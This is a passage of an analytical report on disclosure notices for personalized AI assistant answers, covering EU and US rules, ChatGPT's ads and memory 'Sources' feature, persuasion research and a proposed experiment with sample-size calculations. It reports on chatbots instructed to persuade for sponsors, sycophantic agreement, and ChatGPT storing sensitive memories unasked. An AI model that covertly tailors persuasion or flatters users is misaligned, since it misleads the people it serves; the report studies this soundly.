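In those experiments, the notice that most weakened a chatbot's arguments revealed the chatbot's goal and instructions. None of the laws below requires an AI assistant to show such a notice. Some require companies to disclose that a system is AI, and others require them to disclose who paid for a message or which data they used to choose its audience. None clearly requires a company to tell a user that it tailored an ordinary, unsponsored answer to her profile.

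The last column of the table shows how each rule applies to an unsponsored answer like the second savings plan, which ChatGPT built from the user's salary and spending.

| Rule | What the company must reveal | Would it reveal the tailoring? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That the user is dealing with an AI system | No |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | That the chatbot is not human, if people could be misled | No |
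| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) guides on endorsements | Payment or another tie between endorser and seller | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Who is behind an ad on an online platform, who paid, and the main criteria for choosing its audience | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The main criteria behind a platform's recommendations | Probably not |
| EU Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising | The sponsor, and how personal data determined who got the ad | No |
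| New York's law on algorithmic pricing | That an algorithm used personal data to set a price | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | The personal data a company holds, if the person asks | Partly |

### AI labels

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the official text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers must design chatbots so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This exception could cover many assistants, since nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment recognized the AI without a label.

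The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, changed the timing of a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. These marks help software detect AI-generated text, but they don't show why an assistant gave a reader one answer rather than another.

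The duty to label a chatbot as AI falls on the provider that develops it, not the deployer that uses it, as Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out. If a bank puts another company's assistant on its website, the developer must build in the label. But the bank holds the customer's account data and may be the only party that knows which facts went into an answer. A duty to disclose tailoring would probably have to apply to the bank too.

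California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours. A chatbot that remembers a user's fears could use them to tailor its messages, but the law does not require the operator to disclose how it uses them.

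### Rules about payment, audiences and prices

The FTC's endorsement guides explain how the agency applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. They call for endorsers to clearly disclose a "material connection" to the seller, such as payment or free products, if people would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. By that reasoning, an AI company that a card issuer pays to recommend its card should disclose the payment. Without such a connection, the guides do not call for a notice, however closely the recommendation is tailored to the user's fears or hopes.

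The Digital Services Act goes further for ads on online platforms. Article 26 requires platforms to provide easily accessible information with each ad about the main criteria that determined who would see it and how to change those criteria. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their recommendation systems in their terms and conditions. Both articles apply to services that store information for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks. A private answer written for one person does not fit that description well. Even if Article 27 did apply, the explanation could appear in the terms and conditions rather than alongside the advice.

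Regulation 2024/900 requires something closer to a tailoring notice. When a political advertiser uses personal data to target or deliver an ad, recipients must be told the main parameters and logic used to select them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider this a better model for persuasive AI than an AI label, but note that the regulation does not govern chatbots. The regulation also deals mainly with why a person received an ad, not how the sender chose its arguments.

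New York's pricing law, which took effect in 2025, requires the bluntest notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice does not reveal which data the seller used or whether the price is higher than someone else's. It also covers only the price. If a shop's AI assistant quoted a personalized price and then tailored its explanation to the customer's worries, the notice would disclose that her data was used to set the price, but not that it was used to shape the explanation.

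### What ChatGPT's ad labels reveal

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see ads. Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads but still get personalized answers.

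ChatGPT's ads appear below an answer and are labeled as sponsored. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects ads based on the topic and intent of the conversation, the text of the ad and the page it links to, and hints and targeting choices from the advertiser. If several ads qualify, it ranks them partly by relevance and partly by advertisers' bids. If ad personalization is on, the system can also use the user's past chats, ChatGPT's memories of her and her earlier responses to ads.

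A ChatGPT user can select "About this ad" from an ad's menu to learn why she is seeing it. She can also turn personalization off, but the system still uses the current conversation to choose ads. OpenAI is not initially offering personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before personalized ads begin, which appears to refer to the European launch.

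OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on systems separate from the chat model, and that the model has no access to an ad unless the user shares it. If this is accurate, ChatGPT's ads are more like the search page in the book experiment than the chatbot that argued for sponsored books, because a model without access to an ad can't praise the advertised product or criticize its competitors.

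ChatGPT's answers can still influence which ads a user sees. OpenAI lists the current chat, "including personalized model responses", among the signals for personalized ads. So an answer tailored to a user's debts could help determine which ad she sees beneath it. The ad would carry a label and an explanation, but the answer might not show that her debts shaped it.

OpenAI's early evidence that users accept the ads is thin. A March update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low rates of dismissing ads, but gave no figures. People may leave an ad on screen because they find it useful or have not noticed it. Stable trust is also poor evidence about influence, since the two often diverged in the experiments.

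### What ChatGPT shows when memory shapes an answer

ChatGPT has a separate notice for unsponsored answers. A "Sources" button may appear below a response that draws on personal context. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can open this button to see past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or connected emails that contributed to the response. They can then correct or delete a memory, or mark a source as irrelevant.

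Of the practices described here, Sources comes closest to a tailoring notice with data, though no rule in the table clearly requires it. But OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". The memory summary, a separate overview in the settings, may also leave out details that ChatGPT can use. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered*, written when Sources launched in May 2026, quotes the security executive Malcolm Harkins calling the feature "directionally useful but insufficient on its own" for businesses. According to the article, the context the model reports may also differ from a company's own logs of what the model retrieved.

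Even a complete list would show only what went into the answer. A user might learn that ChatGPT had consulted a chat about her fear of debt, but not that it called a card "safe" because of that chat, or that it would have recommended another card to someone else. ChatGPT may also use memories when writing web searches, so tailoring can affect which facts it finds.

Two other features could make tailoring harder to see. When a user shares a conversation through a link, the sources disappear, so a friend who reads the savings plan gets no sign that it was built around the user's finances. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from. OpenAI does not make clear whether the fact can still shape answers that don't mention it.

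A user who wants an untailored answer can start a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized". She can then compare that answer with a personalized one to the same question, which she can't do with only a list of sources. The comparison is rough because a chatbot may word its answer differently each time, even with the same information.

Other companies also promote memory as a benefit. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how their marketing shifted from saving users from repeating information to knowing them personally. Microsoft's head of AI wrote in 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Users who see memory as a benefit may well take a memory notice as proof that the product works.

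In March 2026, Google launched a tool that imports memories from other assistants into Gemini. Profiles can therefore move between companies, which makes a brief disclosure less informative. A user who saw a notice that Gemini had used a saved memory might not learn that another company's system had inferred it from a remark she made months earlier.

### Why a partial explanation can mislead

Facebook's explanations for its ads had similar gaps. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou and colleagues (2018) bought ads aimed at volunteers, so they knew the true targeting criteria and could compare them with Facebook's explanations. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. When an advertiser combined several attributes, Facebook showed at most one, usually the most common. An advertiser could therefore target people with a rare and sensitive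 interest, add a second interest shared by millions, and leave users with an explanation that mentioned only the second.

Facebook has since changed its explanations, but the earlier ones show how a true statement can leave a false impression. The method used to study them would also suit AI assistants. A researcher could plant a fact in an account's memory, ask the same question many times with and without it, and check whether Sources lists the fact whenever it changes the answers.

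There is better evidence on what ChatGPT stores. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT created nearly all of the memories in their sample without being asked. Under the definitions in EU data protection law, about 28% of the memories contained personal data, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories, such as health. Of the participants with any memories, about 35% had health information in at least one. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not remember sensitive information unless a user asked it to.

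These shares are approximate. An AI model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average. The researchers also identified requests to remember something by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they could have missed requests phrased differently. Still, users could have initiated most of the memories only if the researchers missed a great many requests.

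About 84% of the memories were grounded directly in what users had said. The rest, roughly one in six, went beyond the conversation or departed from it. The study covers an older kind of memory, which kept a list of separate entries. OpenAI's newer version continually rewrites a broader summary, which is harder to check item by item.

### Reasons to disclose even if persuasion stays the same

A notice of personalization could be worthwhile even if it left users as persuadable as before. A person can't meaningfully consent to an assistant's use of information about her health or debts if she doesn't know it has stored that information. A notice could also help her correct mistakes, such as a savings plan based on an old salary. An experiment that measured only how far people moved toward a recommendation wouldn't measure either benefit.

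Disclosure also helps people other than the user. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memory because their participants used their right under Article 15 of the GDPR to get a copy of their data, then donated it. The files recorded each memory alongside the message that had triggered it, so the researchers could work out who had initiated the memory, which they could not have done from a line of text below an answer.

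Outside scrutiny matters most when the problem lies in the differences between messages. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Online Political Microtargeting*, warned that a party could mislead voters by presenting itself to each as caring about a single issue, but a different one each time. Each voter might read an accurate notice and see nothing wrong, but a journalist or regulator who could compare the messages would notice the inconsistency. The same is true when an assistant describes the same card as cautious to one customer and adventurous to another.

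Public statements can also help hold companies to account. If OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and internal records show otherwise, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and auditable because they depend on what the company chooses to report. Without an audit, a notice protects users less from dishonest companies, which are the ones they most need protection from.

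The main objection to disclosure is that it shifts responsibility to users. A company can say that a user saw the notice and could have changed her settings, but this can take a lot of work. Under ChatGPT's instructions, a user who wants to remove a remembered fact has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned the fact, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Deleting the chat alone may leave the memory in place. Few people will do all that before asking which credit card to get, and those with the most pressing money problems may have the least time for it.

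Like the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, a company might also feel entitled to tailor more aggressively once it has posted a warning.

The objection is strongest when a notice replaces a limit on what companies may do, and much weaker against records that let outsiders enforce such a limit. European law already combines disclosure with limits in places. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their ads, but it also bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves and bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. These bans protect users without requiring them to read anything, but to prove that a company had broken them, a regulator would need evidence of how the assistant had tailored its answers.

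## What would a notice of tailoring do in an AI assistant?

No experiment has yet compared the notices that an assistant could attach to a tailored answer. A company or regulator choosing one has to extrapolate from studies of ads, sponsorship labels and chatbots instructed to persuade. Each prediction below has a probability, so a later experiment can show which were wrong.

### Four notices on one recommendation

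Suppose a woman with $10,000 to invest asks an assistant which fund to buy. The company behind Fund A pays the assistant's developer to promote it. The assistant has her salary and savings on file, and she has told it that she worries about losing money. To use invented numbers, suppose that of 100 people like her, 20 would pick Fund A with no advice, 40 after an untailored case for it, and 50 after a tailored one. The tailored advice therefore raises Fund A's share by 30 percentage points, 10 of which come from the tailoring.

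The developer could put any of four notices inside the answer:

- a plain notice: "This answer was personalized for you."
- a data notice: "Personalized for you using your salary, your savings and your worries about losing money."
- a leaning notice: "This answer leans toward views you expressed."
- a goal notice: "A fund company pays us to promote Fund A. We called it safe because you worry about losing money."

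The table gives predictions for the first time someone sees each notice. The last column is the chance that the share choosing Fund A would fall in the predicted range.

| Notice | Share who notice it | Trust in the assistant | Share of the tailoring advantage removed | Share choosing Fund A (50% with no notice) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60–85% | Unchanged or slightly higher | −20% to 20% | 48–52% | 75% |
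| Data | 65–90% | Lower if the data surprise her | −10% to 50% | 45–51% | 65% |
| Leaning | 60–85% | Slightly lower | 0% to 40% | 46–50% | 65% |
| Goal | 60–85% | Clearly lower | 50% to 150% | 35–45% | 60% |

The figures for noticing apply to a notice that is part of the answer. They are lower than the recall rates for notices that researchers kept on screen for 10 or 15 seconds, because a real user can skip ahead.

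A plain notice gives the user no reason to resist. Carrella and colleagues tested a popup worded as a warning, and even that removed only about a quarter of tailoring's persuasive advantage. A neutral notice made a restaurant ad more appealing. A plain notice could therefore slightly help or hurt the persuader.

The data notice's effect depends on which facts it lists. Kim and colleagues found that people lost interest in a product when an ad revealed an unwelcome source of data, but a salary the user supplied herself should cause less offense. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, an assistant that openly cited people's backgrounds moved their confidence less when its tone was neutral, but did not detectably change their decisions. The predicted drop in choices is therefore small.

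The closest evidence on the leaning notice comes from the sycophancy banner tested by Ibrahim and colleagues, which lowered trust slightly and influence even less. Warnings about health answers produced a similar pattern in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026). People who read messages about the risks of AI trusted it less on every subscale, but were about as confident as other participants in their decisions about whether to rely on it. This supports the prediction only indirectly, because it concerns people's confidence in their decisions rather than the decisions themselves.

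The goal notice should have the largest effect, because it is the only one that gives the user a motive to look out for. Its predicted range comes from two experiments. The labels and warning in the book experiment removed about 17% of a chatbot's added influence on real choices, and the intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested removed about 54% of a chatbot's influence on opinions. If the notice reduced the 30-point effect here by those shares, about 45% or 34% of people would choose Fund A. Participants who saw the intent disclosure also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, so the goal notice should also clearly reduce trust.

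The notice could have a large effect even if people had not learned to correct for tailoring. Suppose the goal notice halves the effect of everything the assistant says in favor of Fund A. Then 35% of people would choose the fund in the tailored case and 30% in the untailored case. By the formula, the notice would have removed (50 − 35) / (50 − 40), or 150% of the tailoring advantage, yet tailoring would still add 5 points. The chance that the sentence about her worries would shrink that remaining gap is about even, since nobody has tested such a sentence. Rahman and colleagues propose a very similar disclosure, arguing that a generic notice is too vague and that an assistant should reveal the outcome it favors, whose objective that outcome serves, and how personal information changed its case.

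Any of these notices will probably protect experienced investors more than beginners (60% confidence), because a reason for doubt is more useful to someone who can check the argument. In the stock-ranking experiment, 52.0% of the less experienced participants changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of the more experienced ones. That difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, but the less experienced group also reported feeling more influenced, and that difference remained significant. Knowing about AI may be a poor substitute for knowing about investing. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their knowledge of AI higher trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more.

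### If the assistant has no sponsor, or only agrees

The table rests on the assumption that the assistant serves a sponsor, which makes a drop in the share choosing Fund A look like protection. If there is no sponsor and the assistant recommends Fund A because it suits a user who can't afford a large loss, following the advice may be her best choice. The plain and data notices should change choices by no more than about 3 percentage points (75% confidence), but any drop would mostly hurt users like her.

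An assistant without a sponsor could still display a goal notice, such as "Nobody pays us to recommend this fund." The notice would probably raise trust (70% confidence) and might lead more users to follow the advice. An honest company would deserve both benefits, but users have no way to check whether the notice is true, and a dishonest company could display the same one.

A sycophantic assistant would harm the woman by making her more certain of what she already believes, not by moving her to another fund. Suppose she thinks shares in her own employer are the safest place for her savings, and the assistant agrees. She may then put in more money or stop looking for alternatives. A leaning notice would probably lower her trust a little (80% confidence) and remove less than a third of her added certainty (75% confidence). A plain notice would not help her, and might make her think the assistant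 had considered her circumstances when it had only repeated her opinion.

There are two reasons to hope for more. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that broad warnings fail partly because people don't feel personally susceptible, and "this answer leans toward views you expressed" is harder to dismiss than "it may agree with you". And when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's intent, people silently counterargued more, and the increase did not detectably depend on whether they already supported the policy. People may therefore be able to argue with a chatbot that agrees with them, at least when they have been told its intent.

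The closest field test of specific notices is less encouraging. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second AI model, by default from a different company, to check each chatbot reply for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and overconfidence. The extension highlights any problematic passage and explains the concern. Nearly all of the 45 frequent chatbot users who tried it over two weeks reported being more aware of possible harms, but this awareness did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behavior. With so few people, the study could have missed a substantial change, but it suggests that pointing to the exact sentence does not guarantee that users will decide differently.

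### Tailoring in every answer

An ad is a separate item that can be labeled, but in an assistant, personal information may affect any answer, including ones that look impersonal. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts, and also ran the prompts on the underlying models with no user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' own accounts.

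Personal data can't explain all of that gap, because a chat app also adds its own hidden instructions and features. A second test isolated the effect of history better. The researchers simulated ten users by placing randomly chosen past conversations before 514 exam questions, which GPT-4o mini then answered. On 23% of the questions, at least one simulated user got an answer that the model had not given in ten attempts without history. Ten more attempts without history would also have produced some new answers, so 23% overstates the effect. But if unrelated conversations can change the answer to an exam question, a company will struggle to list the facts that shaped a recommendation.

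If a notice is true of nearly every answer, users learn very little from it about any particular answer. It would be more informative if it appeared only when the tailoring mattered, for example when the assistant would have recommended a different fund to someone it knew nothing about. The company would have to generate the untailored answer as well to find out whether the tailoring mattered.

### Notices that people stop seeing

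A person might see an ad label a few times a day, but an assistant could show the same notice under every reply for years. People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated without consequence, which psychologists call habituation.

The best evidence comes from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed users for three weeks as they saw warnings about the permissions apps requested. Users heeded the warnings substantially less over time, but the decline was much slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and they still heeded most warnings at the end. A security warning usually interrupts people and asks for a decision. A notice of tailoring that is only a line of text under an answer does neither, so its effect should fade faster.

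Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. Three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that people who get used to ordinary notifications also become less responsive to security warnings, even though they can consciously tell the two apart. The problem was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different interaction. A harmless "personalized for you" under every reply could therefore make users less responsive to the rare notice that a sponsor is paying. A company could also deliberately bury the important notice by adding many unimportant ones.

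People may also get used to tailoring itself. In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, people were at first less willing to take advice from a chatbot that had a profile of them than from one that did not. The published estimates imply that this gap had shrunk by about half by the last day. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know things about people feels intrusive until they get used to it. But at the end of the study, people who used either personalized version were still less likely than the others to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is generally acceptable.

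An unchanging notice would probably lose at least half of its effect on choices after three weeks of daily use (70% confidence). If the goal notice in the example reduced the share of people choosing Fund A from 50% to 40% on the first day, that loss would mean at least 45% chose it after three weeks. A notice that appeared rarely, changed its appearance and named the decision the user was making should keep more of its effect (75% confidence).

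### Showing the untailored answer

Even a user who pays attention to a notice has to guess what the assistant would have told someone else. The assistant could show her. Rahman and colleagues recommend showing an unpersonalized version of the case beside the tailored one, along with controls for removing the information used for tailoring, but they have not tested the idea.

In a very small test reported in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), five users of AI research tools compared generic reports on their own questions side by side with reports tailored to papers they had chosen. All five preferred the tailored reports. The tested tool's interface also highlights the personalized passages. The researchers measured preference, and nobody in the test was trying to sell anything, so the result does not show whether such a comparison protects people. It does show that people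 can see the untailored version and still prefer the tailored one. They may conclude, often correctly, that the personal details made the answer better.

Showing the tailored and untailored answers side by side should reduce the tailoring advantage more than a plain notice does (65% confidence), mainly when the two answers recommend different funds. If they recommend the same fund in different words, the user can see that "safe" was chosen for her, but she may also mistake the agreement for a second opinion. If a sponsor is paying, the untailored answer would promote Fund A too. In the example, the untailored answer accounts for 20 of the assistant's 30 points of influence. Side-by-side answers would therefore leave most of a sponsor's influence intact (80% confidence) unless the untailored answer came from a system with no stake in the sale.

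Two answers also take longer to read than one, and some of the differences between them will be due to chance. An assistant could generate several untailored answers in the background and show one only if most of them disagreed with the tailored recommendation.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to test these predictions needs four groups, one for each quantity defined at the outset: a tailored message with no notice (T), an untailored message with no notice (U), a tailored message with a notice (D) and an untailored message with the same notice (V).

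Each participant would get $20 to divide between two funds and would later receive whatever the investment was worth. The funds would track the same shares, but one would charge higher fees. An assistant would recommend the cheap fund in half the conversations and the expensive one in the other half, using the same facts whether or not it tailored its arguments. The main outcome would be the percentage of the money each participant put into the recommended fund. A notice that made people more discerning would lower that percentage much more when the assistant recommended the expensive fund than when it recommended the cheap one.

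The notice could read, "This assistant is trying to get you to choose Fund A and may adapt its arguments to what it knows about you." Because tailoring would be assigned at random, this would be true for everyone who saw it. Participants would answer questions about noticing and trust after making their investment decision, so the questions could not make them suspicious beforehand.

An experiment on notices needs a pilot study to set the stakes, because if nearly everyone makes the same choice, the experiment can't show whether a notice changes it. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their book experiment, almost everyone gave up the book for $2, so they lowered the offer to $1.

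### How many people it would take

The following sample size is an original calculation. Its only empirical input is the spread of responses, adjusted for people's starting opinions, in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. They compared groups of 497 and 509 people and estimated that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.77 points (95% interval 4.36 to 9.19).

1. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the standard error was (9.19 − 4.36) / (2 × 1.96), or about 1.23 points.
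2. The standard error of a difference between two groups is the spread multiplied by √(1/497 + 1/509), which is 0.063. The spread was therefore 1.23 / 0.063, or about 19.5 points.
3. The notice's effect on tailoring is (T − U) − (D − V), the advantage without the notice minus the advantage with it. With n people in each of the four groups, its standard error is √(4 × 19.5² / n), or 39 / √n.
4. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). So n = (2.80 × 39 / effect)².

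Suppose the tailoring advantage is 3 points. If the notice removes all of it, the effect is 3 points and n is about 1,325, for a total of 5,300 people. If it removes half, the effect is 1.5 points and n is about 5,300, for a total of about 21,000.

Comparing only the two tailored groups, with and without a notice, would require a quarter as many people. But that design could not show whether the notice corrects for tailoring or just makes people distrust everything.

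The assumed advantage matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Assumption | People needed to detect complete removal | People needed to detect halving |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of 3 points, spread of 19.5 | 5,300 | 21,000 |
| Advantage of 3 points, spread of 30 | 12,500 | 50,000 |
| Advantage of 0.43 points, as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues | 258,000 | 1,030,000 |
| Yes-or-no choice, with tailoring raising it from 40% to 50% | 3,000 | 12,300 |

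The second row is there because people may vary more in how they divide real money than in how they rate a policy. An experimenter should therefore avoid political opinions and choose a decision where personal facts matter and tailoring is likely to have a large effect.

Showing that a notice does *not* help takes slightly more people. An equivalence test would need about 23,000 people to establish that a notice changes a 3-point advantage by less than half, if the notice truly did nothing. Testing all four notices against a shared pair of groups without a notice would take ten groups, or about 53,000 people if each group were large enough to detect a halving of the advantage. Checking whether a notice protects people more from the expensive fund than from the cheap one would take about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

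These are large numbers, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their study of AI persuasion. Researchers could also use fewer participants if each made several investment decisions, some after tailored advice and some after untailored advice. Each participant should stay in the same notice condition throughout, because someone who has seen a notice once may be suspicious of every later answer.

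A single session would still measure only a first reaction. Some participants should keep using the assistant for at least three weeks and then make another investment. The notice would stay the same for some of them and change for others. An AI company could run this longer study more easily than a university, since it already has the users, the memories and the untailored mode. But it would also have the most to lose from publishing evidence that its notice had stopped working.
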